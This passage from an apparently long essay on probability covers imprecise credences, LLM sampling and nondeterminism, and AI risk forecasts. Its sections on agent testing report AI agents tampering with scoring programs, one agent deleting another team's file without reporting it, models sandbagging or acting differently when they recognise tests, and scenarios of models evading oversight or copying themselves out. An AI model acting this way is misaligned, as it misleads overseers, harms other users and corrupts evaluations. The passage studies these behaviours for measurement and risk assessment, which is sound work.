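Now most people choose black or yellow, because they know that exactly 60 balls would win. But no credences fit both choices. The first choice requires a higher credence in red than in black. The second requires a higher credence in black than in red, because yellow wins under either option.

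Ellsberg found that many people kept to their choices even after he had explained the conflict to them. Defenders of coherence can call this a mistake like Clara's, but Clara would probably change her credences once she saw that they added up to 1.2. People who avoid the unknown proportion can point out that they know less about black than about red, a difference that a credence of 1/3 in each doesn't show.

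### Ranges instead of numbers

An *imprecise credence* keeps the difference. The person has a set of credence functions, each obeying the probability axioms, instead of just one. For Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set assigns 1/3 to red, but the values for black range from 0 to 2/3.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such a person should judge each bet by its lowest expected value across the set. The bet on red is worth $33.33 under every probability in the set, while the bet on black could be worth nothing, so she chooses red. In the other pair, "black or yellow" is always worth $66.67, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33.33, so she chooses "black or yellow". Most people make the same two choices, and this rule lets her explain them.

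But a person with a wide enough range may be unable to learn. Suppose she knows nothing about a bent coin, so she includes every prior of the form Beta(a,b), the family from which Ines and Tom took theirs. However many tosses she sees, they barely change some of these priors, so her credence in heads still ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The statistician Peter Walley avoided this by including only priors of equal strength. If a + b is always 2, her range starts out just as wide, but after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it runs from 0.699 to 0.701. This works well, but the choice of 2 is no easier to justify than a choice of value for Carnap's λ.

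Evidence can even make a precise credence vague. Suppose a fair coin has landed under a cup, and your friend has drawn a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Your credence in heads is 1/2, and your credence in black ranges from 0 to 1. Your friend, who has seen both, tells you that either the coin is heads and the ball is black, or the coin is tails and the ball is yellow. For any credence q in black, Bayes's rule now gives heads a credence of

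(1/2 × q) / (1/2 × q + 1/2 × (1 − q)) = q.

So your credence in heads now ranges from 0 to 1 as well. If your friend had told you the opposite, it would have become 1 − q, which has the same range. You knew in advance that either report would leave you with no idea how a fair coin had landed, and under the worst-case rule you might pay not to hear it. Statisticians call this *dilation*. Some philosophers think it refutes imprecise credences. Others accept it, arguing that your friend really has linked the coin's outcome to something you know nothing about.

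In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga raised a problem about making choices when your credence is a range. Suppose your credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other. With the first, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With the second, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. But the first bet has an expected value of −$5 if your credence in rain is 0.8, and the second has an expected value of −$7.50 if it is 0.1. If you judge each bet by its lowest expected value, you turn down both and give up a certain $5.

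You could avoid this by planning for both bets together. Elga replies that your decision about the second bet would then depend on whether you had taken the first, even when that makes no difference to what you can still win or lose. A person with a single credence in rain never has this trouble, because whatever that credence is, at least one of the two bets is worth taking by itself.

Some decisions don't depend on where in the range the right number lies. Before the *Challenger* launch, someone who studied earlier rockets might have put the risk of losing a Shuttle anywhere between 1 in 25 and 1 in 100. Every figure in that range was at least a thousand times the managers' estimate.

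## When an AI system behaves unpredictably, where is the uncertainty?

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and usually get different answers, whereas nobody could fly the same Shuttle mission twice. A person can therefore use the frequencies of past answers to estimate how likely each reply is. She is also close to the position that Laplace could only imagine, because a computer program carries out every step that leads to the reply, and someone with the right information could follow them all.

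### From scores to words

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that writes its reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's *weights*, usually billions of numbers that training has fixed, turn the text so far into a score for each token the model could add. Suppose the text is "The weather tomorrow will be", and there are only three candidates. The program converts a score z into a probability by the formula

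p = e^(z/T) / (the sum of e^(z/T) over all the candidates),

where T is a setting called the *temperature*. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the highest score.

| Candidate | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| rainy | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| cold | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "sunny" if the number is below 0.665, "rainy" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "cold" if it is higher. If the number is 0.71, the program adds "rainy" to the text, calculates new scores and draws another number.

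These numbers are normally pseudorandom, and the same starting number, or *seed*, always gives the same series. So anyone who knew the weights, the input, the settings and the seed, and could reproduce the arithmetic exactly, could compute the reply in advance. A user who gives "rainy" a credence of 0.245 doesn't know the seed, much as Spiegelhalter's audience didn't know how the coin under his hand had landed.

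An objectivist can still point out that, over many seeds, "rainy" comes up in about 24.5 percent of replies whatever anyone believes, just as red comes up on nearly half the spins of a roulette wheel. The generator's even spread is also easier to explain than the spread of a croupier's spins, because engineers designed the generator to produce it. If the seed came from a quantum device such as NIST's beacon, any chance in quantum measurements would carry over to the reply, but everything after the seed would still be calculation.

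### Why replies vary with sampling turned off

At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The lab gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let it write 1,000 tokens each time.

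The model wrote 80 different replies across 1,000 runs, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the replies.

The differences start with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which scores higher.

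The replies varied because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. One user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation had been that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time. But when the lab made a chip repeat one large multiplication 1,000 times, the results agreed to the last bit.

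The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, however, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, compared with 26 seconds with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on the lab's work. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the chips can also change replies, and in models that reason at length, a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought, much as small errors grew in the three-body simulations.

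The server is still deterministic, because it produces the same output when given exactly the same set of requests. But the user's question alone does not determine the reply, because something outside her conversation also affects it, just as starlight from outside the solar system affected the woman who noticed Sirius.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning

Engineers ask where a model's uncertainty comes from because they want to know whether more data would reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the conventional answer that further information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty (usually written "aleatoric" in machine-learning papers). Its example of aleatory uncertainty is a fair coin, for which no additional context would allow a better prediction than 50 percent.

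A coin toss is a poor example, because knowing which side starts on top allows a slightly better prediction. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also uses a coin, but to argue that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is clear only within a chosen model. Uncertainty that is aleatory in one model may be epistemic in another that includes the coin's full physical state.

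A popular formula measures both kinds with entropy:

H(outcome) = average of H(outcome | hypothesis) + I(outcome; hypothesis).

The average is meant to be the aleatory part, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which hypothesis was true. The last term, the epistemic part, is how much we would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out the true hypothesis. Suppose we know that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which. We give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each. It is all aleatory for the fair coin and all epistemic for the trick coin.

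Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, find that researchers disagree even about cases like the trick coin. Those who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictions of the remaining hypotheses differ say it is as high as it can be. Those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain say it is close to zero, because only two of all the possible biases are left. Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatory uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain no matter how much data she collects. Some researchers count this error as aleatory because even the best straight line has it, while others don't because a curve would remove it. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study in which estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations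 between 0.8 and 0.999.

The division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also depends on which features we measure. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes two classes that overlap when we look at one feature but separate when we add another. Adding the feature lowers the aleatory uncertainty but raises the epistemic uncertainty, because the same cases are now spread more thinly over a larger space. Frank's insurer had this problem when each extra detail about him left fewer people to compare him with.

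*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that we can't call an uncertainty reducible without saying what data we could get. Some uncertainty is due purely to missing knowledge, and a single observation from a different source would remove it, but no amount of data from the usual source will. The paper calls this *mechanism-reducible* uncertainty and treats it as a separate category.

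*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from a decision and measuring a person's or a program's uncertainty by the loss it should expect if it acts as well as its beliefs allow. If someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and her penalty is the squared error of her forecast, her expected loss is 0.21. We can then ask how far we should expect new data to reduce this loss, without deciding whether the remainder is due to chance. The paper also treats any learning method that uses random numbers as a deterministic one that takes a seed as an extra input.

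I think these papers are right that "aleatory" usually means only that a particular model will not reduce the uncertainty further, but that does not show that there are no objective chances. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the category mixes uncertainty that is irreducible relative to a chosen model with uncertainty built into a fundamental theory. Radioactive decay may belong to the second kind, depending on how one interprets quantum mechanics, but the draw of a token from a known seed certainly does not.

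### How often do AI agents cheat?

Most people care less about the wording of a reply than about whether a system will do something harmful. Developers now use language models as *agents*, which carry out tasks through actions such as running programs and editing files. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, scores each model by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range of scores for the 20 models tested, from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did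 not report the deletion.

A difference that large is unlikely to be due to sampling error. Smaller differences may be, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Each score is a frequency in a set of tests that somebody chose, so the reference-class problem applies to it. An average of 4 percent could come from an agent that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company that uses the second agent mostly for tasks like that one scenario would see it cheat most of the time, while a company with no such tasks might never see it cheat. A user has to judge which scenarios her tasks resemble to apply the score to her work.

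How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent under the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent under the strictest one, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. For four models, though, warnings increased cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found much less, including one by NIST that found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs. The audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing, which makes their rates harder to compare.

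The measured rate of cheating also depends on who or what detects it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits them. Asking the agent is not a reliable alternative. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that models it questioned after they had tried to cheat described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the institute's rates, from 475 runs per model, as 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the runs were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the figures don't show which of the three models cheats most.

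Records from real use don't depend on which tests someone chose to run, but they rarely show how often a system misbehaves. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has published 3,607 incidents reported by users, 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and nobody knows how many uses went well or how many incidents went unreported.

### A thousand runs without a failure

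An agent that completes 1,000 test runs without failing may still have a failure rate above zero. If each run independently fails with probability p, the probability of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.003. If the failure rate were above 0.3 percent, 1,000 clean runs would therefore have a probability of less than about 5 percent, so statisticians call 0.3 percent a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. For any large number n of clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n.

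A subjectivist can use Laplace's rule of succession instead. After 1,000 runs with no failures, it gives the next run a 1/1,002 probability of failure, or about 0.1 percent. The two figures are compatible because one is an upper limit on the long-run failure rate and the other is a credence about the next run. Someone who starts, like Laplace, by treating every rate as equally probable should end up 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent.

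Neither figure is very reassuring for a system in wide use. A rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 failures in a million runs, and a rate of 1/1,002 about 1,000.

Both calculations also assume that a real task is like another test run. In de Finetti's terms, the person has to treat the test runs and the real ones as exchangeable, so that it makes no difference which came first or who set the task. NIST (2025) discusses this as *external validity*, meaning whether a result holds outside the study that produced it.

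### When a model recognises a test

The assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 that an agent never misbehaves, and 0.1 that it misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises all the tests, 1,000 clean runs were certain under both hypotheses, so Bayes's rule leaves your credences unchanged. Your probability that it will misbehave in the next real task should still be 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent, which is five times Laplace's figure and higher than the supposed upper bound. Another million such tests would not change it, just as 1,000 ordinary tosses could not settle Tom's suspicion that the coin would land tails on every later toss.

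Suppose the testers disguise 100 of the 1,000 runs so well that the agent treats them as real. If your suspicion were correct, the probability that all 100 would be clean is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Seeing no failures should reduce your suspicion from 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent. This uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, because reducing it takes a different kind of test rather than more tests.

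There is evidence that current models react to being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. In one assessment, the model tried to work out what the test was for and adapt to it. In about 70 percent of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, and its strategies were ineffective.

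This shows that we can't correct for the problem by assuming that real behaviour is always worse by some fixed amount, since a model that misreads a test may distort the result in either direction. It doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The model also behaved badly in some tests. Forkast reports that METR, another evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before.

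Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn the answers from training data. But a scenario that no model has seen before can still look artificial.

### Probabilities that belong to the machine

The people who use or test an AI system are uncertain about it, but the system has incomplete information too. Jaynes built his book *Probability Theory* around an imaginary robot whose probabilities describe its own information rather than the objects around it.

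Bayesian Programming turns this view into a method for writing programs. Designers specify a machine's *preliminary knowledge*: which variables matter, which are independent of each other, and what form each probability distribution takes. The machine then learns from data, and any two machines with the same preliminary knowledge and data must reach the same probabilities. Valid calculations can still lead to wrong conclusions if the preliminary knowledge is wrong, just as valid logic can if the axioms are false.

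The argument is strongest for a machine that has to act. Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a door that somebody has either locked or left open. The objective chance that the door is locked, if there is one, is already 0 or 1, but the robot can't plan with that number because it has no way to tell which it is. If its only information is that the door was locked on 30 of the last 100 evenings, it should use a probability of about 0.3. Another robot, whose microphone has just picked up the sound of a key turning, should use a much higher figure, and neither robot would be making a mistake. An objectivist can accept all this and add that the frequency of 30 in 100 is still a fact about the door.

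The argument is harder to apply to a language model, because its token probabilities are about text. A probability of 0.245 for "rainy" is not a credence of 0.245 in rain, since some of the probability for rain might have gone to "wet". The fork in the replies about Feynman is a real example, where both continuations were true because Queens is part of New York City. Their first tokens must have had nearly equal scores for rounding to reverse their order, but this near tie did not indicate doubt about where Feynman was born. The split of 992 to 8 did not match the model's probabilities either, because it came from how rounding varied with batch size.

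Nobody wrote down a language model's preliminary knowledge, so its designers can't check it item by item as Bayesian Programming recommends. They can ask the model to state probabilities and score them as they would any forecaster's. But a stated probability of 1/2 for heads would not distinguish a fair coin from one that has either two heads or two tails, when we don't know which. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want agents to explain why they are uncertain, what the possibilities are and what information would help. If a user asks when the museum opens without naming one, the agent should ask which museum she means, because a probability for each possible opening time would be of little use to her.

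## Are degrees of belief about the risks of AI good enough to act on?

Testers can estimate how often an AI agent cheats by running it hundreds of times. The next century will happen only once, so nobody can estimate the risk of an AI disaster this way, but people still give probabilities for it. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making models behave as intended, put the probability that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. An objectivist could say that the world has some tendency to end up that way but cannot measure it, so in practice the figure is Hubinger's credence.

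The main argument for using these degrees of belief is that people have to make decisions before they have anything better. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to prevent a disaster that would cost $20 billion. If it declines because the disaster seems too unlikely, it is acting as if the probability were below 5 percent, even if no one says so. Stating the number lets other people challenge it.

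*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a 2024 essay by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because we can track whose predictions about AI come true. People can also revise their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that answered a question about AI's effect on society in the summer of 2025 and returned to it in 2026.

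### A chain of six probabilities

One way to estimate the risk is to break the disaster into steps. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. An *existential catastrophe* destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or in some other way. Carlsmith considered one route to such a catastrophe, in which AI systems take power from people, and gave each step a probability assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

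| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan and that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
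| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is valid here because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Carlsmith published his estimate of about 5 percent in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10 percent by May 2022.

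The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the third step should be assigned 30, 40 or 50 percent, especially since Carlsmith admits that he defined the steps imprecisely.

The number of steps can also affect the result, because people are often reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1. Someone who gives 90 percent to each of six steps ends up with 53 percent, but she would have ended up with 28 percent if she had divided the same story into twelve steps and given 90 percent to each. There is no single correct way to divide the story. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument with somewhat different claims, and lists as a separate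 precondition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so the total risk could be higher than the product of the chain's probabilities.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that if we are very unsure about each step, an average can also hide how the risk is distributed. Suppose there are three independent steps, and we think each has a probability of either 90 or 10 percent but have no idea which. Each step then averages 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 12.5 percent. But there is a 50 percent probability that at least two of the steps are unlikely, in which case the risk is below 1 percent, and a 12.5 percent probability that all three are likely, in which case it is 73 percent. In Bates's own calculation, the best estimate is 1.6 percent, and the risk is more likely than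 not to be below 3 percent.

Someone who has to bet immediately should still use the 12.5 percent in the three-step example, because it is her credence that the disaster will happen. The spread matters if she can learn more before betting. Nearly three quarters of the risk comes from the case where all three steps are likely, so she has good reason to pay for research that could show whether that case is the real one.

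### Asking many people

The other common method is to ask a lot of people. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Their probabilities for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were far apart:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
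| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers then brought together people from the two ends of the debate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

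The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts, superforecasters and the public several times a year. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's results from May and June 2026. Panel members answered a question about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They considered two scenarios, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

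| AI progress up to 2030 | Median expert's probability by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two kinds of forecaster were much closer on smaller disasters, and the superforecasters were more worried than the experts. The median expert gave a 62 percent probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The public's figure was 35 percent.

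These numbers are easy to misread because surveys use the word "catastrophe" for very different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic within five years. These estimates are far higher than the panel's 1 percent by 2030, but they use a much lower threshold. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in this study, whereas the panel's threshold was 10 percent of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

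Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe the answers. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of one early question in *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events, not to estimate how probable the events were.

### The case against the numbers

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all such estimates. They think these estimates are unfounded, though they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. In their view, a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a tested theory, or her own record, and all three fail here.

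They admit that there is never one correct reference class, even for car accidents. But there the choice might change an estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, none of which helps us predict whether anyone will build an AI system far more capable than people, or lose control of it. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* about counting deaths that AI has already caused. There have been too few to show a trend, and any trend would be about today's systems, which are not the ones people fear.

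A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from data on thousands of small ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Cotra is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) she still called the science of losing control of AI "nascent". She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months.

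Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good record on elections carries over to forecasts of extinction, and that ordinary scoring can detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

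Underestimating a risk is easy to detect, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages forecasters to report the upper end of the range they have in mind. They also suspect that estimates are biased upward because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

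They also argue from political legitimacy that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that bans companies from publishing the weights of their models owes them an explanation, and a forecast of 3 percent is not an adequate one. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. Their longer essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that policy should aim mainly at reducing uncertainty and at resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the harm when something goes wrong.

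### Does the uncertainty favour inaction?

A reader commented on the 2024 essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

They would presumably answer the first half of this by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. They use this principle to explain why they examine only the reasons for thinking that forecasts are too high. The principle is reasonable for a ban on publishing models, but it is about who has to justify what, and it doesn't make the risk any smaller. People who would be harmed in a catastrophe could also say that nobody justified the risk to them.

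The calculation about the two forecasters is less damaging than it looks, because its enormous numbers apply only when the two answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough under the logarithmic score, or roughly 1,000 if all of them concern events with a true probability below 1 percent. People can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks in a field with many rare events, such as insurance. But nobody has 1,000 settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the practical conclusion still holds for now.

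When Lina Khan was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her views as optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, and they take the episode to show that policymakers can't interpret such numbers. But the episode also supports giving numbers, because without hers nobody would have noticed that she meant something so different by "optimistic".

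### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on those questions with the outcomes. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

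| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, Bayes's rule would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65. The real factor is much smaller, because someone who underestimates AI in general will be wrong about all four. The results also concern only how quickly AI improves, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether AI will cause human deaths.

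Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect faster progress in whatever technology they study, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

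Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who takes the extinction estimates seriously should prefer the superforecasters', because experts usually forecast worse. This record counts against that claim, because the experts in this tournament did no worse than the superforecasters, and did better on AI. But the record supports the larger claim that we can't use past scores to decide whose estimate of the risk to believe. The institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their probabilities for disasters by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

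Defenders of credences can accept all of this, because they only need to claim that a poorly supported number is better than an unstated one. Since the tournament's forecasters stated their numbers, we can see who was wrong about AI progress and by how much, but the tournament gives no reason to trust the difference between 0.38 and 3 percent.

### A risk rated in words

Companies that build AI have to judge the risk of their own models, and they may prefer words to numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the models the company had on 15 July. One section considers whether a *misaligned* model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might misuse its access inside an organisation, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

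Like Carlsmith, Anthropic divides the risk into factors. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that each kind of misalignment contributes the product of three terms, which are roughly how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely it is that nobody would stop the harm in time. For misalignment already observed, Anthropic rates the first term high and the other two low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall risk rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

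Words avoid false precision, but we can't multiply them. If one reader takes "low" to mean 10 percent and another takes it to mean 1 percent, multiplying two "low" probabilities gives 1 percent for the first reader and 0.01 percent for the second. The two could read all 186 pages and agree with every rating, yet reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

Much of the argument also relies on no one having seen severe misalignment. Anthropic holds that its models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight, so severe misalignment would probably have been discovered. As with clean test runs, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the problem was to show up. If someone starts with a credence of 10 percent, finding nothing reduces it to 1.1 percent if monitoring would detect severe misalignment nine times out of ten, but only to 7.2 percent if it would do so three times out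 of ten.

In October, the evaluator METR published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

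Jurkovic and colleagues were consistent in sharing a conclusion while rejecting most of the evidence for it. A best guess is a credence, and it can be low even when there is little evidence. But a guess that depends on limited capabilities gives no reason to expect a low risk from the next, more capable model, and a single word or number would have hidden that dependence.

### When does a precaution pay?

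Whether such estimates are good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs L units. If the probability of the disaster is p, the expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution pays if

p > 1/L.

If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold for taking the 1-unit precaution is a risk of 0.1 percent. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the risk at 0.38 percent, which is an expected loss of 3.8 units without the precaution. An AI expert at the 75th percentile put it at 12 percent, an expected loss of 120 units. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, but both should take the precaution because both estimates are above the threshold.

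If the disaster would cost only 20, the threshold is 5 percent. The expert expects to lose 2.4 units and should still pay for the precaution, but the superforecaster expects to lose less than 0.1 and should not. The median expert, at 3 percent, should not pay either. The medians of the two groups lead to different choices only if the loss is between about 33 and 263 times the cost of the precaution.

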